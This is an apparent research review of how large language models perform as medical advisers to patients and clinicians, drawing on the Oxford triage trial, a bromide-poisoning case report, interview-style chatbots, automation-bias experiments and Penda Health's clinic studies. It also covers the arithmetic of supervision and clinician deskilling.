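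A developer could measure the share by comparing two models, as in a test of the effect of fringe pages, but covering all medical text. One model would be trained on an ordinary corpus. The other would be trained on the same corpus after clinicians had identified false and outdated passages and the developer had replaced them with accurate text of the same length on the same subjects. Deleting the passages instead would also change how much text about each disease the model was trained on.

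The next step would be to test both models on the same patients, with full and with incomplete histories, and with search switched off. If E is the share of wrong diagnoses, the share of errors due to bad text would be:

(E for the ordinary model − E for the cleaned model) / E for the ordinary model

Suppose the ordinary model is wrong in 20% of cases and the cleaned one in 17% (these figures are invented). Bad text would then account for 3/20, or 15%, of the ordinary model's errors. A wider gap in cases with incomplete histories would suggest that models rely more on bad text when they have little information about the patient. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,600 cases per model if each were tested on different patients, and probably fewer if both were tested on the same ones. The developer would also need to train each version several times, because two models trained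 on identical text can differ by chance.

The New York University poisoning experiment did part of this, but the team judged whether passages were harmful instead of counting wrong diagnoses. The team also chose how much false text to add, so the result doesn't measure the damage done by false text already on the web. Tian and Rizoiu traced how false facts affected decisions, but they worked mostly with capital cities. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on diagnosis, though a developer could have done so privately.

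## What happens when patients rely on the answer

Most accuracy tests give the model a complete description of the case. At home, patients have to describe the case themselves, choose among the model's suggestions and decide whether to see a doctor. A mistake at any of these steps can cancel out the benefit of an accurate model.

### From symptom to decision

The patient first decides which symptoms to mention, and doctors depend heavily on this information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic British study in which the history alone gave the diagnosis in 66 of 80 outpatients. But doctors take a history by asking questions, because patients often don't know which details matter. Someone with gallstones may type "my stomach hurts" without adding that the pain is under the right ribs and follows fatty meals.

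The wording of the question also affects the answer. A person who asks "Could this be related to stress?" will probably get an answer about stress, even if the symptoms fit something else better.

The model's answer then usually lists several conditions, with some advice about urgency. The patient has to judge which one fits, without a doctor's training and often without test results. They may choose out of fear or because of a web page they read recently.

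Finally, the patient decides whether to stay at home, book an appointment or go to an emergency department. People can choose correctly even with the wrong diagnosis. For example, someone who mistakes meningitis for bleeding in the brain will still call for help.

### The Oxford trial

A randomized trial led by the University of Oxford measured how people and models perform together. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

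Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best of five responses: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to report.

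The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list.

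The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly. The table compares those results with what the models mentioned in conversation with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
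| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, where random guessing would score 20%. The control group did about as well on the level of care and better on the conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. Given the 34.5% ceiling for the groups with a model, that ratio implies that the control group also named one less than half the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

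The scoring may explain a little of the gap, because participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average and a longer list is more likely to contain a match.

### Where the right answer was lost

For GPT-4o, the figures show roughly how much was lost at each stage. It mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, compared with 94.7% when it had the full scenario, so the conversation preserved about 69% of its success:

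65.7 / 94.7 ≈ 0.69

At most 34.5% of participants' answers then included a relevant condition:

34.5 / 65.7 ≈ 0.53

So participants kept the right suggestion at most about half the time, and less often if some of them already knew or guessed the answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain.

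In another example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care for possible bleeding around the brain. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue, but the other symptoms were alarming enough that a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

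Some mistakes came from the models alone. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two others, the model first answered correctly but added wrong answers after the participant gave more details.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in the final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The scenarios covered only real diseases, but people who have this much difficulty would probably struggle to reject a quack diagnosis from a model.

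Bean and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to poor communication in both directions. Users gave the models too little information, and the models did not convey their correct suggestions effectively. The researchers add that small changes in wording can change an answer, which makes it hard for users to learn when to trust a model.

Exam scores did not predict these failures. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of licensing-exam questions correctly, while participants who used it got fewer than 20% of the matching scenarios right. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to real participants' scores on this task. Developers therefore can't substitute simulated patients for tests with people.

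The participants were imagining an illness, so they didn't have real symptoms or the fear that comes with them. Most of the conditions were common, and the companies have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether newer models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it. Bad medical text can explain little of this gap, because the same models usually named a relevant condition when given all the facts.

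### Trust in wrong answers

People may not notice when an answer is wrong. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public rated medical answers from doctors and AI but could not reliably tell which were which. On average, they rated inaccurate AI answers 4.06 for trustworthiness, doctors' answers 3.85 and accurate AI answers 4.26. Only the accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors'. The experiment predates current models, whose more fluent answers could make errors even harder to spot.

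Other experiments found less trust in AI. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of such research, reports that people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. These results can be compatible, because people may discount advice labeled as AI-generated but still find the text itself convincing. The review also notes that most of this evidence concerns people's intentions rather than their actions.

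*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* tested whether people changed their judgment of how urgent a case was after consulting either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. When Ada gave the wrong advice to people who had started with the right answer, 8 of 29 switched to a wrong one. When it gave the right advice to people who had started with a wrong answer, 63 of 170 switched to the right one. More people ignored good advice than followed bad advice, but Ada also gave good advice much more often.

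In the Oxford trial, participants who used GPT-4o named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, but were more likely to recommend language models for medical purposes.

### The bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a patient who harmed himself after consulting ChatGPT. The 60-year-old man, who had no psychiatric history, came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. At first he said he took no medicines or supplements.

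His blood tests gave the doctors their main clue. His chloride reading was 126 units (milliequivalents per liter), well above the normal range of 98 to 108. Doctors often check such results with the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate:

141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The gap is normally positive, so the negative result suggested that the chloride reading was false. The hospital's test can register bromide, a chemically similar substance, as chloride. After talking to poison-control specialists and ruling out other causes, the doctors concluded that he most likely had bromism, or bromide poisoning. A later test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter of blood, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range.

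The man was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. During his first day in hospital he began to see and hear things that were not there, and he tried to escape. Doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him fluids and an antipsychotic drug. He recovered over three weeks and was still well two weeks after leaving.

Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He then read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", as the report puts it. He bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months.

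His doctors never obtained the conversation, so nobody knows what he asked or what warnings he saw. Based on the timing, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both of which OpenAI has since replaced. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Some news accounts go further than this evidence allows. Digital Trends, for example, reports as fact that ChatGPT told the man to replace table salt with sodium bromide. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, under which its products are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

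The case concerns a diet rather than a diagnosis. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so the man may have read a true statement that was dangerous only because he applied it to food. Asking what the substitute was for would probably have exposed the danger.

### What case reports can show

A case report can show that a type of harm is possible and help doctors recognize the next patient, but it can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended safely or how many other injuries went unreported. An estimated 230 million people use ChatGPT for health questions each week. At an invented rate of one in a million, 230 of them would be seriously harmed each week, but a trial the size of Oxford's would almost certainly include none of them.

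The report also cannot show what the man would have done without ChatGPT. He had already decided to give up chloride, and a web search might have led him to the same substitute. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) notes that people can also get bromism from medicines and supplements.

Journals are more likely to publish strange cases than ordinary ones. Bromism is rare and produces a distinctive blood result, so the doctors had good reason to ask what the man had been eating. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone with early bowel cancer and the tumor is found a year later, the case will look like any other late diagnosis. The doctor may never learn about the chat, and no established system collects reports of such cases.

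Studies of self-diagnosis do not fill this gap. In one study, described by Baydili and colleagues, Zada and colleagues gave GPT-4 incomplete, open-ended questions like those patients ask. Expert and non-expert evaluators both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases, but the researchers did not count misdiagnoses or delayed treatment.

### Systems that ask questions first

If patients leave out important symptoms, the software could ask about them. In the experiment with Ada and ChatGPT, Ada raised the share of correct decisions about urgency from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. Ada asks users a series of questions, which may explain the difference, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

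In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of asking questions by using one model throughout. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible conditions, two with standard medical questions and two with questions the model chose.

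The researchers compared each list with the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a clinician. Accuracy averaged 27.57% higher in the four interviewing versions than in the user-led version. The right condition was among the top five suggestions in 77.5% of cases when the model asked standard questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers may therefore not need a fixed questionnaire, as long as the model keeps asking questions.

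The result is good evidence that interviews help a model find the right condition. But only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some may have known it before they described their symptoms. The study also had no group without AI, and the accuracy figures don't show which suggestion people believed or whether they sought the right care. In the Oxford trial, participants did not take up about half of the correct suggestions. Google, whose researchers ran the interview study, has since released several newer models.

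*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) was a smaller Google study that used a newer model with real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE chose its questions based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. It summarized each patient's account and asked for corrections before suggesting anything. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know which lists came from AMIE rated them about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners.

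A physician watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one for safety. The true rate of such stops could still be about 3%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 conversations (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. The physician corrected any errors right after the chat, and every patient had an appointment. The results therefore don't show what would happen to someone who used AMIE alone at home.

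*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) tested a more limited use of AI, helping patients prepare for appointments. In this Google study, 802 US adults used either a structured assistant or a plain chatbot built on the same model. The assistant, which collected background information and helped write a list of questions for the doctor, prepared people better than the plain chatbot. Clinicians judged both to be safe. Participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings.

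### Compared with what

A chatbot can be worse than a good doctor and still help someone who cannot see one. Almost every country has too few primary care doctors, and many uninsured Americans cannot afford a visit. For these people, the realistic alternative is a web search, a relative's advice or no help at all.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that online health information is often fragmented and hard to judge, and that web search results can make people anxious by emphasizing severe or unlikely diseases. A chatbot can combine the information and answer follow-up questions.

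People also make many mistakes without any help. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Laypeople were right 47.3% to 62.4% of the time, and language models 57.8% to 76.0%. Someone who followed a model's advice might therefore do somewhat better than someone who decided alone. But the Oxford participants did not reliably follow the models, and they did no better than people who could search the web.

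That comparison may understate how useful chatbots are, because the control group could use the NHS website, which is free and carefully edited. The trial did not test whether chatbots help more when people can find few reliable pages in their own language. They might, though the model may also have been trained on fewer good pages in that language.

The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the advice is too cautious or not cautious enough. In the experiment with Ada, participants recognized 68.2% of emergencies before using ChatGPT and 90.9% afterward, though the study was too small to rule out chance. But the share of minor cases they correctly judged safe to treat at home fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Extra caution might leave an uninsured person with an unnecessary bill, but it could also get them to hospital in time.

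Patients whose doctors have failed to find a diagnosis may also benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had not. Like the bromide case, this shows what can happen but not how often. Models may plausibly help such patients more than most, because these patients often have test results and specialists' letters to share. But people with unexplained symptoms are also the most likely customers for quack diagnoses, so they especially need a doctor who can test the model's suggestions.

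Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, argue that banning medical use of chatbots is probably impractical and could lead people to hide it. They propose making such use safer, partly by teaching patients to verify what a model tells them. The Oxford results suggest that many people will find this difficult, especially those with no clinician to ask.

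## What happens when clinicians defer to the answer

A clinician can check a model's answer against the patient in the room, which someone alone at home usually cannot do. Clinicians catch some wrong answers this way, but they accept others and sometimes reject good advice.

### What a clinician adds

An examination can produce information that is missing from the written record. Michigan Public (2026) reports that in Nairobi, an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes prompted a clinical officer named Njeri to listen to an infant's heart. (Clinical officers train for about four years and provide much of Kenya's primary care.) She heard a whoosh that was not in the notes, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

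Clinicians also choose each question based on the last answer. A model can do this too, and interviewing users made Google's symptom chatbot more accurate. But a chatbot that receives only text can't feel a rigid abdomen, and it can't notice that a patient hesitates when asked about alcohol.

Local disease rates supply the prior odds in Bayes' rule. In a clinic where 20% of feverish patients have malaria, symptoms with a likelihood ratio of 4 raise the probability to 50%, but where only one in 200 has it, the same symptoms raise it to only 2%. A clinician who works in one place learns roughly how common the disease is there, but a model may not, because most training data come from high-income health systems (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Developers can add local information. The team behind the Nairobi tool gave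 it Kenyan guidelines and stopped it from requesting tests that the clinics did not have.

Clinicians can also wait and examine the patient again. Early appendicitis often resembles an upset stomach, and a second examination six hours later may distinguish the two better than any question asked at the start. A clinician who sends the patient home is responsible for what happens in those six hours, and so has reason to explain when the patient should come back. If the first diagnosis was wrong, the clinician may also find out and learn from it.

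### When a probability is high enough to treat

Even a perfectly accurate probability does not settle what to do. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding when to treat without a certain diagnosis. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treatment gives a benefit B to someone who has it and does harm H to someone who does not. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so treatment is worthwhile when:

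p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives the treatment threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

The patient with a swollen calf came from a group in which one person in 100 has a blood clot, and after a positive blood test the probability of a clot was about 8%. Blood thinners can stop a clot from reaching the lungs, but they can also cause serious bleeding. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, and the patient falls just below it. A recent bleeding ulcer might make the harm five times larger, which would raise the threshold to 5/(5 + 10), or 33%. A patient who dreads a clot far more than a bleed might reasonably have a threshold of 5% and take the drug. In practice a doctor would usually order an ultrasound scan first, so the threshold matters most when no further test is available in time.

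A modest error in a model's medical knowledge can change this decision. If unreliable text led the model to double the blood test's likelihood ratio from 9 to 18, the calculated probability would be 15% instead of 8%, and the patient would receive a drug that the correct figure did not justify. For a quack diagnosis whose treatment helps nobody, B is zero and the threshold is H/H, or 100%. The treatment is never worthwhile, because no probability can exceed that threshold.

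### The arithmetic of supervision

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion when other available information shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. In medicine, a clinician may prescribe a drug because the software suggested it, or overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm.

A simple formula shows how much a supervising clinician improves on the AI:

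team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, o is the share of its right answers that the clinician wrongly overturns, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the clinician puts right. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician overturns 3% of its right answers. If the clinician corrects 30% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy is:

0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.903, or 90.3%

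At that rate, supervision adds almost nothing. If the clinician corrects 70% of the wrong answers, accuracy rises to 94.3%.

Supervision improves accuracy only if clinicians correct more answers than they spoil, which requires c to exceed a × o / (1 − a). The table keeps o at 3% and varies the AI's accuracy.

| AI alone | Team, c = 0.3 | Team, c = 0.7 | Value of c needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
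| 80% | 83.6% | 91.6% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 90.3% | 94.3% | 0.27 |
| 95% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 0.57 |
| 99% | 96.3% | 96.7% | impossible |

If an AI is 99% accurate, a clinician who overturns 3% of its correct answers lowers overall accuracy even after correcting all of its errors. But accuracy counts all errors equally, so a clinician who catches only the most dangerous ones may still save lives while lowering overall accuracy.

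### How often clinicians catch wrong answers

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives estimates of both o and c. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists believed an AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below applies the formula to those 40. A radiologist who followed every suggestion would have scored 70% on them.

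| Radiologists | Right suggestions overturned (o) | Wrong suggestions corrected (c) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% | 71% |

The least experienced readers would have done better if they had accepted every suggestion, even though nearly a third were wrong. Experience helped mostly with spotting errors. These figures should not be read as rates for ordinary practice, because they come from a simulation with far more errors than a hospital should tolerate in a real product, and a rating could count as wrong if it was just one step off on the scale.

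Clinicians do better in some tasks. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, which implies a c of about 0.75. Even so, 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. A doctor trained to read heart tracings can check the computer's reading against the tracing, which may explain the higher c.

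Checking is harder when the error is a false medical claim in fluent text. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, and that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often. Baydili and colleagues report that signs of authority and professional identity affect whether people check a claim. An invented rule that reads like a hospital protocol has those signs. In MedMisBench, such rules misled models more often than a patient's opinion did, and they may well mislead doctors for the same reason.

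A clinician who checks the AI's answer may consult the same literature that caused the AI's error. For 16 months, a doctor who doubted a chatbot's account of bixonimania could have found apparent confirmation in a peer-reviewed journal. If clinicians correct 70% of the errors that their reference sources contradict but only 10% of those that the sources repeat, and the two kinds are equally common, they correct 40% of errors overall (c = 0.4). The 90% accurate AI and its supervisor then reach only 91.3% accuracy together. Clinicians have a better chance of catching errors repeated in the literature if they use other evidence, such as an examination finding that does not fit the diagnosis.

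Showing clinicians the model's reasoning has mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of physicians reading radiology cases, found that explanations helped them identify and correct a model's errors. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation probably helps when it contains a step the clinician can recognize as false, and may do harm when every step sounds plausible.

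### A trial with deliberately wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of automation bias in physicians using a language model. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left the recommendations unaltered for the rest.

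*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who received unaltered advice with physicians who received flawed advice. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the participants' possible diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

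These averages include the three cases in which nobody had altered the advice. If both groups did equally well on those, physicians in the flawed-advice group were right on only about 62% of the altered cases:

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7

Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some may not have seen the errors. Among those who did, probably fewer than 62% reached the right diagnosis.

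The trial was small and used written cases, and the researchers chose clinically significant errors. It is good evidence that wrong advice leads trained physicians to worse diagnoses than sound advice does. But because the trial had no group without AI, it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better with no model.

The problem persisted with a newer model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, so the second group must have missed errors they could have caught.

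### Good advice that clinicians did not use

An earlier trial, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, found that physicians gained little from a model that did well on its own. It randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use GPT-4 with conventional resources or conventional resources alone, and gave each an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. On the same cases, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

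This may be partly because the physicians lacked practice in writing prompts. Some may also have formed an opinion first and used the model only to confirm it. Physicians who copied the model's answers would have scored higher, so the problem was not automation bias.

Later trials were more encouraging. In 2025 Goh and colleagues reported on 92 physicians who decided on treatment and next steps in cases that revealed new information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized simulation in which physicians received suggestions while still talking to the patient. Its results suggest that the benefits may be larger when physicians have AI training or when the model is part of a planned joint workflow, but it also found signs of overreliance. A workflow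 that leads physicians to follow more of a model's good advice can also lead them to follow more of its bad advice, which a trial may miss if it measures only average accuracy.

There is little evidence on how often physicians copy a model's assessment in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomized trial, used a chatbot to prepare cases before patients saw a specialist. A classifier did hardly better than chance at identifying which physicians' notes came from consultations with the chatbot's help, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but physicians who ignored the chatbot's assessments would produce the same result, and these comparisons could easily miss a few copied errors among many consultations.

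### The Penda Health studies

The best evidence that a language model can help clinicians with real patients comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network where Njeri works. Its tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background and checks the record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, yellow means optional advice, and red means a warning that the clinician must read before continuing but can still reject.

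*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, a difference of one error for every 18 visits.

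Giving clinicians the tool was not enough on its own. In the first month, clinicians with it ignored many red warnings and made only 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, a difference that could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed each one how their rate of unresolved red warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who could not see the warnings.

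The reviewers judged written notes, so the improvement may partly reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error, though this is more likely to hide a real effect than to create one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better.

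The reviewers also found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green mark for diagnosis. That figure includes visits where the clinician could not see the mark. A clinician who takes a green mark as proof that the diagnosis is right will therefore often be wrong.

Agweyu and colleagues then tested almost the same tool in a randomized trial that measured what happened to patients. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

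After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that the tool prevents treatment failures. Before adjustment, the failure rate was higher with the tool, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the other.

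The notes did improve, as in the first study. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool. Fewer errors in the notes may not lead to fewer treatment failures, because many common illnesses get better within two weeks even after a poor diagnosis. Hospital admissions and deaths would be a better measure, but only 31 patients in the trial were admitted or died. The researchers cite a calculation that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

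A panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These must include at least 289 cases where the clinician followed part of the advice. Clinicians in these clinics more often resisted good advice than accepted bad advice.

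Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so the effect might have been larger with coaching. Penda already had regular audits and high standards, so it may have had less room to improve than a typical clinic. Both studies used GPT-4o, and no one has published a retest of either tool with a newer model.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Clinicians who rely on a model for years may become worse at catching its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The AI used there marks possible growths on the video and is not a language model.

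*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to mark growths during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One possible explanation is that doctors who expect the computer to mark growths search the image less actively.

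The study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors to use AI, so the patients, workload or choice of which procedures were done without AI could have changed at the same time. It compared only the three months before and after the software arrived. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a later commentary, advises caution in interpreting the result.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% afterward. After adjustment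 for differences between patients, their rate after AI was not significantly higher than their rate before it.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their study could have missed a small lasting loss, especially because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. But the results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced doctors. The Polish drop from 28.4% to 22.4% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside the Norwegian range of 0.76 to 1.12.

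Other studies found no decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, though doctors may have improved with practice over that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

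It is unclear how far this applies to diagnosis with a language model, which depends more on reasoning and less on visual search. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. The clinicians who saw the warnings seem to have learned from the tool, or at least learned what to write to avoid a warning. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last without the tool.

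### Who should have the last word

Many doctors hold that a clinician must always make the final decision. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, for example, calls continuous physician supervision essential for preventing the spread of false information. Clinicians can examine the patient and weigh the patient's priorities, and someone must be accountable for the result. Supervision also protects against false claims in a widely used model, which can affect every clinic that uses it on the same day rather than just one doctor's patients.

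The opposing view is that a clinician who overrides a more accurate system harms patients, even with good intentions. Goh and colleagues' first trial and the review of Penda's warnings both support this, since clinicians in each had good advice and left much of it unused. If every AI answer had to wait for a physician, many patients would also get no answer where doctors are scarce, as in sub-Saharan Africa. Agweyu and colleagues put the number of physicians there at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

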